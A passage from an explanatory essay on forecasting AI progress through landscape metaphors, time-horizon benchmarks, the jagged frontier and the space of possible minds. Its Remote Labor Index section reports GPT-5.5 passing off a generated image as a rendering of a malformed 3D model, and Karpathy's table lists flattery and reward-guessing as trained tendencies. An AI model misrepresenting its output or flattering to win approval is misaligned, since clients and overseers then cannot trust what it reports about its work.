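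One assumption of the model is that any progress helps machines with every skill, because water has one level. Moravec expected this because computers are universal machines, which can run any program given enough speed and memory. But a computer powerful enough to fold laundry can't do it until somebody writes or trains the software, and AI companies choose which skills to work on.

Skills also fall in a fixed order, from the lowest to the highest. This order is the most testable part of the model because it doesn't depend on how fast the water rises. If a skill falls before one on lower ground, that is evidence against the map.

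The rising-water metaphor also leaves out the possibility that people retake the lead from a machine, as Kasparov briefly did in chess. Deep Blue won the first game of their 1996 match, but Kasparov found its weaknesses, won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. He lost the rematch in 1997. When people can study a machine and adapt to it, the lead may change more than once.

Moravec based the heights in his landscape on human evolution. The peaks are skills that mattered for survival, and he assumed that whatever evolution had perfected in people would be hard to reproduce in machines.

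In the model, each task is also either dry or flooded, but real AI systems succeed on some attempts and fail on others. A more realistic version gives each task a probability of success that climbs from near 0 to near 1 as the water rises past it. Workers would get little warning before a machine can do their job if that climb is steep, and years of warning if it is gentle.

### Whether skills have fallen in the expected order

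The early part of the order was right. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic first and at draughts and chess much later, all while robots could barely cross a room.

Theorem proving is harder to judge. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. Moravec reasonably took this as a sign that the water had reached the foothills, but most research mathematics remained beyond computers for decades afterwards.

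Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

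Theorem proving is more like a mountain than a single foothill, since the two proofs came thirty years apart. The water reached the lower slopes in the 1990s and the upper slopes only in the 2020s.

Moravec expected machines to "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" only once the highest peaks were under water. But chatbots could discuss almost any subject years before AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is the reverse of the expected order if mathematics is a foothill and social interaction a peak. A defender of the map could reply that chatting is only the lower part of social interaction, which also includes reading faces, building trust and leading a group. That may be true, but if every label covers a whole mountain, and forecasters choose which part they meant after seeing what AI can do, the map fits any outcome.

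Moravec's placement of physical skills has held up better. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, still lists playing soccer among the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and people are still waiting for household robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers. But the water has reached part of this peak. Self-driving cars and trucks are on public roads, and Narayanan considers the cars much safer than human drivers. Driving takes constant perception and quick corrections, though a self-driving car controls wheels and steering rather than legs and hands.

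### Moravec's paradox

The landscape metaphor grew out of an older claim, now known as Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are easy for computers and vice versa. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

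He explained this by evolution. The parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement encode a billion years of experience. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly, which makes it seem harder than it is. If he is right, forecasters can use human evolution to predict AI progress, and should expect machines to automate science before housework.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. A test would plot how hard many tasks are for people against how hard they are for AI. Researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking only of tasks that interest them. Programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, and nobody discusses them. Problems that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or identifying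 hit songs, attract little serious research because there is little progress to report.

In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and AI, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for AI. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people does not predict its difficulty for AI. But if researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 200 fit Moravec's paradox perfectly.

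A list of memorable examples is therefore poor evidence for the paradox. The paradox may still be true, since nobody has a fair sample of all tasks to test it on, and it isn't clear what one would look like.

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs Moravec admired, such as STRIPS in the 1970s, solved neat problems like stacking blocks but failed outside them. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines, so abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that machines find easy. Narayanan suggests that progress depends partly on whether a machine can get fast, accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, but no one can immediately tell an AI which of a million legal arguments are good.

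Narayanan's strongest example is computer vision, which people cited as a classic case of Moravec's paradox until AI became much better at recognising objects around 2012. Knowing that vision had evolved over hundreds of millions of years did not help anyone predict the breakthrough. But the same episode supports Moravec's belief in computing power. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, and Narayanan says they had to wait until researchers started using graphics chips, which supplied the necessary power. Moravec may have been right that growing computing power would let machines match more human skills, but wrong about how hard each skill would be for them.

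The Riemann proof also fits Narayanan's explanation better than the evolutionary one. Evolution gives no reason why machines would master conversation before research mathematics, but a language in which a computer can check every step provides the feedback he describes. The proof is harder to reconcile with his view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, at least in mathematics.

### A survey of ordinary work

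*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer sample of tasks for one part of the landscape. The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. The MIT FutureTech researchers used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model might save at least a tenth of a worker's time, 63 percent of the total. They had GPT-5 turn these into short, self-contained assignments, which 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in up to 700 words.

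People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

Mertens and colleagues wanted to know how steep the shoreline is. In what they call a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at many tasks at once. They used the time a task takes a person as a measure of its height and fitted this curve to the ratings:

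log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(T)

T is the human working time in minutes. The unit must be minutes, because only minutes give the median task, which takes 2.75 hours, a success rate of 60 percent, the average in the survey. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 0 means 50 percent. For a 10-minute task, log10(T) is 1, the log-odds are 0.75 and the chance of success is 68 percent. The chance is 62 percent for a 100-minute task and 55 percent for a 1,000-minute task, which is almost 17 hours of work. Making a task a hundred times longer therefore lowers the models' chance of success by only about 13 percentage points.

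In every kind of job, success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. In about half of the job families, task length had no statistically detectable effect on success. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The best models available in the second quarter of 2024 succeeded on about 60 percent of 90-minute tasks, and those of late 2025 on more than 70 percent. Mertens and colleagues project that, if this pace continues, success rates will reach 88 to 97 percent on most of these tasks by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

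Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is the same progress as the rise in success rates, but it sounds much more dramatic because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Similarly, a one-metre rise in water moves the shoreline much further on a flat beach than on a cliff. If success fell four times as steeply with task length, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

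The survey leaves out Moravec's peaks. It excludes purely physical work, so the highest success rate of any job family, 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair, applies to the written side of those jobs and not to the repairs. It also excludes work that involves opening files, using software or exchanges with other people. A rising tide in this sample is therefore evidence about written answers to well-described problems, which are a large but fairly low-lying part of the landscape.

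### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also measures tasks by how long they take people, but its curves are much steeper. Its main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which an AI is expected to succeed 50 percent of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. To time tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR has skilled professionals do them and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on each task, fits a logistic curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

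The horizon has grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

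In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is close to the earlier trend, since five hours in late 2025, doubling every four months, gives 40 hours a year later. A working week is also well above the 24 hours that Cotra, who now works at METR, gave in January 2026 as her median forecast for the end of the year.

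The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

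The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its height in the landscape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes form a plateau in the landscape, and water that reaches its edge will spread across it quickly without rising much.

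METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, and AI does worse on less tidy work. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50 percent horizon on the company's own research was therefore only about two hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares horizons at an 80 percent success rate. He estimates that METR's trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours by September, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from inside OpenAI. The 26.7 hours is Naam's own extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement, and some tasks that OpenAI's staff assigned may have been impossible. Even so, only very large errors could close the gap.

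In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar shortfall at Epoch AI. None of the six models tested on the organisation's real work tasks met its standard for employees, not even the two that top its capabilities index.

Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. METR's update included tasks in which models designed new tests of AI or scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models scored the arguments worse than people did. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two findings about test design are hard to reconcile unless a test can meet the bar without being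 useful.

All this suggests that the water level is not the same everywhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by trial and error. The water seems to be rising faster over those skills than over others.

### Why one slope is four times steeper

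Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their own data and to METR's 2025 data. The slope was −0.27 for their data and −1.08 for METR's. The table compares the two curves, both set to 62 percent at 100 minutes so that only their steepness differs.

| Human working time | MIT slope | METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 83% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% | 35% |

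They rule out several explanations. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data, some of which take only seconds, barely changes the slope (to −0.99). Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The curves for individual models are also gentle, so mixing strong and weak models isn't the cause.

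Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with definite answers, whereas theirs come from the whole economy and often have many acceptable answers. But two pieces of evidence suggest that this doesn't fully explain the difference in slopes. In their own data, computing and mathematical jobs have a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average. And in OpenAI's figures, which come from real research work, success fell 11 points when task length doubled, from 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour ones. Near the middle of the curve, a doubling lowers success by about 2 points on the MIT slope and about 8 on METR's.

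A better explanation may be the number of steps the AI has to get right in a row. Mertens and colleagues show mathematically that their curve can arise when a task is a chain of steps and one fatal error ruins the result. The slope is steeper if longer tasks have much longer chains. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) likewise found that AI agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. In the MIT survey, each model wrote one short answer from a description that already contained everything it needed, even for a job that takes a person 17 hours, much of it spent finding information and fixing mistakes.

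The ratings may also flatten the curve, because random errors in a yes-or-no outcome pull both ends towards the middle. If workers misjudge one answer in five at random, a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time will appear to succeed 74 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time will appear to succeed 26 percent of the time, though Mertens and colleagues don't expect such noise to bias their results much. METR's automatic scoring has less of this problem, but it can miss faults that a person would notice.

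We can't tell from either slope how suddenly AI will take over a particular task. Mertens and colleagues conclude from their gentle curve that AI is less likely to catch individual workers by surprise. But suppose a model always succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks that each take 90 minutes, and always fails at the other 40. If its successor masters ten more, average success rises only from 60 to 70 percent, while the people who do those ten tasks see AI go from useless to reliable in one step. METR's data show something similar. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. To find out how common such jumps are in ordinary jobs, researchers would have to give the same tasks to successive models several times each, as METR does with software.

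## Uneven ability: superhuman at some tasks, weak at others

GPT-5's results were uneven even among software tasks that take people similar amounts of time, so length alone doesn't explain which ones the model can do. This is an example of the "jagged frontier", an irregular boundary between what AI can and cannot do that doesn't match how hard people find the tasks. If the frontier is jagged, an AI's success at one task is weak evidence that it can do another task that looks no harder.

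### The experiment with consultants

The term comes from an experiment with management consultants, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, when there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professional work.

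Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in writing prompts. One assignment, inside the frontier, was to think of a new product and plan its launch, in 18 smaller tasks. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality.

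The other assignment, a business case outside the frontier, required combining a spreadsheet with interviews. The researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants reached the right answer. In the two groups with GPT-4, 60.0 and 70.6 percent did, an average of 19 percentage points lower.

The experiment shows that professionals had trouble seeing where the frontier was, since many who would have solved the second assignment alone got it wrong with GPT-4's help. It can't show how much of a consultant's work lies outside the frontier, because the researchers designed that assignment so that GPT-4 would fail.

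### From simple errors to poor judgment

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, points out that a person who is good at one thing is often good at similar things, but that this doesn't hold for AI. In 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school-level math problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190, because size doesn't affect the count.

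Some apparent skill is memorization. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had already seen the earlier problems.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how training data can produce a gap in ability. Bhatia trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9 percent of 3,000 randomly scrambled puzzles it had never seen. But it failed a puzzle one move from finished, and assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

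Only about one random arrangement in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random puzzles would usually contain none that easy. The model was bad at easy puzzles because it was trained on almost none. A developer who knew about the gap could presumably close it by adding easy puzzles to the training data. Finding the gap is harder, since few people would think to test a model that solves hard puzzles on one that a six-year-old could finish.

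By late 2026 the gaps had changed. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who worked on the consultants' experiment, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. He writes that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

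In one test, Mollick asked the AI to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The AI researched the 35 major works on the reading list, built a website about them and had other AI agents check its claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The AI fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

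新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes another of Mollick's tests. A team of agents had built 3D worlds for two days and made 328 of them. Mollick told the agents to stop building new ones and polish the ones they had, and they wrote themselves 87,000 words of rules.

This change fits Narayanan's suggestion that AI improves fastest where it gets quick and accurate feedback. For example, a computer can check a sum more easily than it can judge whether a website is boring.

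Mollick's account is one person's impression of one model. He teaches entrepreneurship, so he is well placed to judge its business plan, which he says would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the test before finding out whether the model could run the business. In April 2025 he had already said that two much weaker models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, could credibly be seen as a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025), so the label can't measure the progress between those models and the newer one.

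### Weak steps and whole jobs

An uneven AI overtakes people on different tasks at different times, rather than at a single moment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. But in the same month, Mollick had to tell Fable 5.2 that its web pages were boring.

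Unevenness also holds back the automation of whole jobs. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and an AI gets each of nine steps right 99 percent of the time and the tenth right 50 percent of the time. If the steps fail independently and nobody corrects the mistakes, the AI completes the job about 46 percent of the time (0.99⁹ × 0.5). It would average 94 percent on a benchmark that tested the steps separately.

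Making the nine good steps perfect would raise the completion rate only to 50 percent. Raising the weak step to 99 percent would raise it to 90 percent. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Once somebody solves it, everything that depended on it can advance at once. A job can therefore go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding because of one improvement, after years in which the AI got better at the other nine steps with little effect. (Institutions such as drug regulators can also be bottlenecks, but those belong with the view of AI as an ordinary technology.)

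A company can also give the weak step to a person. If that person does one step in ten and never fails, the job succeeds 91 percent of the time. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris and colleagues (2026) suspect that very uneven systems will tend to work alongside people for this reason, while more even ones could replace them rapidly once they are cheap enough. They offer no data, but if they are right, workers would get less warning of being replaced by an even system than by an uneven one.

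### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development and data analysis. A professional had already completed each project, in a median time of 11.5 hours and for a median price of $200. The agents received the same brief and files. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

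In October 2025 the best of the six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Evaluators found that 46 percent of the agents' work was poor quality, 36 percent was incomplete and 18 percent was corrupted, with some overlap. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.17 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and then 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, in an update that *Import AI 464* (Clark 2026) dates to July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

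The rate rose by about 13 points in the nine months to July and by more than 25 in the next four. Part of this acceleration is expected, because success rates usually climb slowly near zero and faster in the middle. On the log-odds scale, which adjusts for this, the monthly gain still rose from about 0.22 to about 0.33.

Better equipment accounts for some of the progress up to July. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise each draft. A gap can close because the AI gets better tools, even if the model itself hasn't improved.

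Gaps that look fundamental can evidently close in about a year. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues described most economically valuable remote work as far beyond AI agents, but 13 months later an AI could do two fifths of the projects in their index. The other three fifths may take longer, since they are probably harder. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team, so even a score of 100 percent would not mean that AI could do all remote work.

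The results also suggest that how long a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took people longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. METR found that success fell steeply on longer tasks, but most of its tasks are technical. In this sample, which ranges from jewellery design to audio editing, the kind of work seems to matter more than its length.

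AI is bad at checking visual and interactive work, and this weakness affects many of the projects. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator instead of a real rendering. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry. If checking is a reverse salient, an AI that learned to do it well could improve at many kinds of work at once.

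### A proposal to give up on AGI

Some researchers conclude from this unevenness that AGI is the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) want the field to build specialised systems that learn fast.

They argue first that people aren't general either. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people don't notice what they're bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a program that is not especially hard to write.

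They also argue that generality limits how well an AI can do each task. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no single learning method is best for every problem, so a method that suits some problems does worse on others. With limited resources, an AI that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist.

Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They say a definition of AGI based on performance needs an endless list of tests.

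Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Hassabis means what a brain could learn without those limits.

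The "no free lunch" argument against general systems is weaker than it looks, because the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Fable 5.2, a single model, wrote a business plan, a literature course and games for a tiny keyboard. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that broad models work by specialising internally, since some send each query to a particular part of the network. Specialising this way may be good engineering advice, but a system that can do everything is still general, even if its parts are specialised.

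The goal Goldfeder and colleagues propose is also more general than its name suggests. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, and the AI has to exceed people, not just match them. However, it may start out unable to do a task as long as it can learn. Measuring how fast it learns also requires deciding which tasks count and how much to weight each one, as a single score does. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful.

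The emphasis on learning speed could still improve forecasts. A forecaster could choose new tasks, record how long AI takes to outperform people at each one once developers start working on it, and see whether that time is shrinking.

### Whether the gaps will last

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* compares two drawings of AI's future. In one, by the writer Tomas Pueyo, human ability is a circle, and AI is an irregular blob inside it that grows until it covers the circle. In the other, by the data scientist Colin Fraser, AI is a spiky star whose points grow longer while the gaps between them stay deep. Fraser then redrew human ability as a star too, because people also have weaknesses, such as slow arithmetic.

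The essay's examples of gaps include counting the letters in "strawberry" and deciding whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9. If Mollick is right that simple errors are no longer the main problem, such gaps were temporary, which favours the blob metaphor. Poor taste may be harder to fix, or it may be the next gap to close.

A model's abilities can also remain uneven while its weakest ones steadily improve. Morris and colleagues treat the level of AGI as a floor of general ability with spikes rising above it. They score a model on each task by how many standard deviations it is above or below the human average, cut off at 3 in either direction. Their jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those scores, so it is 0 for a model with the same score on every task, whether that score is above or below the human average.

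| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Assuming human scores follow a normal distribution, the weaker skill, visual reasoning, rose from about the 15th percentile of people to about the 68th in one generation. The model's abilities also became more even, which a higher floor doesn't guarantee. If both scores had risen by 0.5, the floor would have risen but J would have stayed at 1.50.

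Two tests can't establish a trend, and the design of the index can make AI look more even than it is. The mathematics test has a maximum of 15 points, which is only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average, so Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve. The index also caps scores at 3, so a chess engine ten standard deviations above people would count as 3, and J could fall while AI's best skills pulled further ahead. Morris and colleagues expect AI to stay uneven, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacks.

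Researchers would have to follow the same failures over time to tell lasting gaps from temporary ones. People tend to collect whatever AI currently gets wrong, so new failures replace solved ones and the gaps look permanent. A fixed public list can make lasting gaps look temporary, because developers can train on it. A fairer test would give each new generation of models the same private list of tasks that today's models fail, with the same tools and budget. Each task would need close variants, like the kiwi problem with and without the small kiwis, to show whether a model had learned the skill or only the example.

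The Remote Labor Index comes close to this, since 230 of its 240 projects are private. But a rate of 41.3 percent could mean that AI succeeds at about two fifths of the projects in every category, or at nearly all of them in some categories and none in others. Results for each category over several generations would distinguish between these cases. If the weakest categories rise along with the rest, the gaps are probably temporary, but if they stay near zero while the average climbs, Fraser's star is the better picture.

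## The space of possible minds and the search through it

Whether AI's gaps will last depends partly on what kind of mind developers are building and partly on how far their present methods can take them. People use a landscape to picture each question. In the first landscape, every point is a possible mind, and points far apart are very different minds. In the second, height stands for performance, and developers are climbers who may be on the wrong hill. Both are different from Moravec's landscape of human skills.

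### Mapping the possible minds

The computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed mapping the possible kinds of mind in a 1984 paper, "The structure of the space of possible minds", which the science writer Philip Ball quotes at length in *The Book of Minds* (2022). Sloman started from familiar differences between adults and infants, between people, chimpanzees and mice, and between all of these and machines. He wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He described a space with many boundaries and many extremes, which "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy" and includes devices as simple as thermostats. Researchers would map it by listing what each system can and can't do, then working out which mechanisms give it those abilities.

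The boundaries matter for forecasting. Adding a single memory cell lets a thermostat store yesterday's temperature, which no improvement to its thermometer could do. If minds differ in this way, some abilities will arrive suddenly when a system gains the right mechanism, and improving its other parts won't bring them sooner.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) describes a space that includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but never did, and every AI that people might build. Ball thinks the mapping of this space has barely begun.

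In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky drew his own map, which he called mind design space. Humanity is a tiny dot on it, because all people share one brain design. The dot sits inside a region of minds that are smarter than humans but still recognisably people. A larger region around that one contains everything those minds might grow into, and the rest of the map contains all other possible minds, including most possible AIs. Yudkowsky warned that two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, so the question of what "AIs" will do has no single answer.

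He backed this up with a count. A description of up to a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) could specify about 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds. A claim that all of them share some trait therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has the trait has that many chances to be true. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treated all minds as software and proved that there are infinitely many.

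Neither number measures the variety of minds, because adding an unused line to a program produces a new program but not a new mind, and most long strings of bits would do nothing if a computer ran them. Some claims are true of all possible minds, however many there are. For instance, no mind can list all the prime numbers, because there are infinitely many.

### From a large space to strange minds

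The size of the space of possible minds is no evidence about which part of it training reaches, because developers don't pick a mind at random. So although almost all possible minds are unlike ours, it doesn't follow that the AI people build will be too. Similarly, almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, yet almost every book in a shop is readable, because writers don't choose letters at random.

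Yudkowsky's own, more modest advice in 2008 was not to generalise about all minds. MinibearRex (2012) opened a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter stcredzero distinguished the practically boundless set of possible AIs from those that people could invent in the near future. Forecasts are about that smaller set.

A better argument for strangeness starts from the process that shapes the mind. In his November 2025 essay *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the pressures on animals with those on language models.

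| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the process favours | Surviving and reproducing in a dangerous world, often in groups | Predicting human text, then earning rewards on set problems and approval from users |
| Tendencies it produces | Fear, curiosity, seeking status, forming alliances | Imitating any kind of writing, guessing what will earn the reward, flattery |
| Cost of failing at one task | Possibly death | Usually very little |

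The last row gives a reason why AI's abilities are uneven. An animal that is very bad at one important thing may die as a result, so evolution pushes animals towards all-round competence, whereas a language model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" stays in use. In an interview that Willison quotes, Karpathy called language models "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because developers train them to imitate what people have put on the internet.

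Karpathy admits that the contrast is muddled, because the models are still rooted in human writing. Imitating text should make a model more like people, while trial and error on problems with checkable answers should make it less like them, since nothing in that process favours human methods. The mix of the two is therefore a better guide to how strange an AI will be than the number of possible minds. Companies that use similar text and training methods should also get similar models, however many kinds of mind are possible.

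The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows both influences. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language, with no traditional paper in English. Mathematicians usually write proofs for each other, but no one could read this one through. Still, it answers a question that a person asked in 1859, and it is written in a language that people designed.

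### Kelly's hills

In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, Kevin Kelly, who criticized the idea of a single scale of intelligence, pictured possible minds as a landscape. Each hill is a type of mind, and a mind is higher up the better it suits that type of thinking. Kelly suspected that the landscape might be rugged, with many separate hills. A mind could then perfect itself on one hill but be unable to cross to a higher one, while a less polished but more flexible mind got further. He thought a mind's type mattered more than its power.

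Kelly was mainly interested in whether a mind can make a greater one. Some minds can only imagine a greater mind, others can design one, and a few might start a chain in which each mind designs the next. The chain could stop if one mind can't design a greater one. He didn't know whether people are clever enough to design a mind greater than their own.

Kelly then added that a mind that can't design its superior may still be able to set up conditions in which one emerges. He had the web and Google in mind, but neural network training is a better example. Developers choose the data, the network and the goal, and an automatic process finds the billions of numbers that make the model work. Nobody could write those numbers by hand, so people may not need to understand a greater mind to produce one.

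He also conceded that "we are totally ignorant" of the shape of this landscape, so it might be smooth. His essay describes how progress could get stuck but gives no evidence that it will.

### How a climber gets stuck

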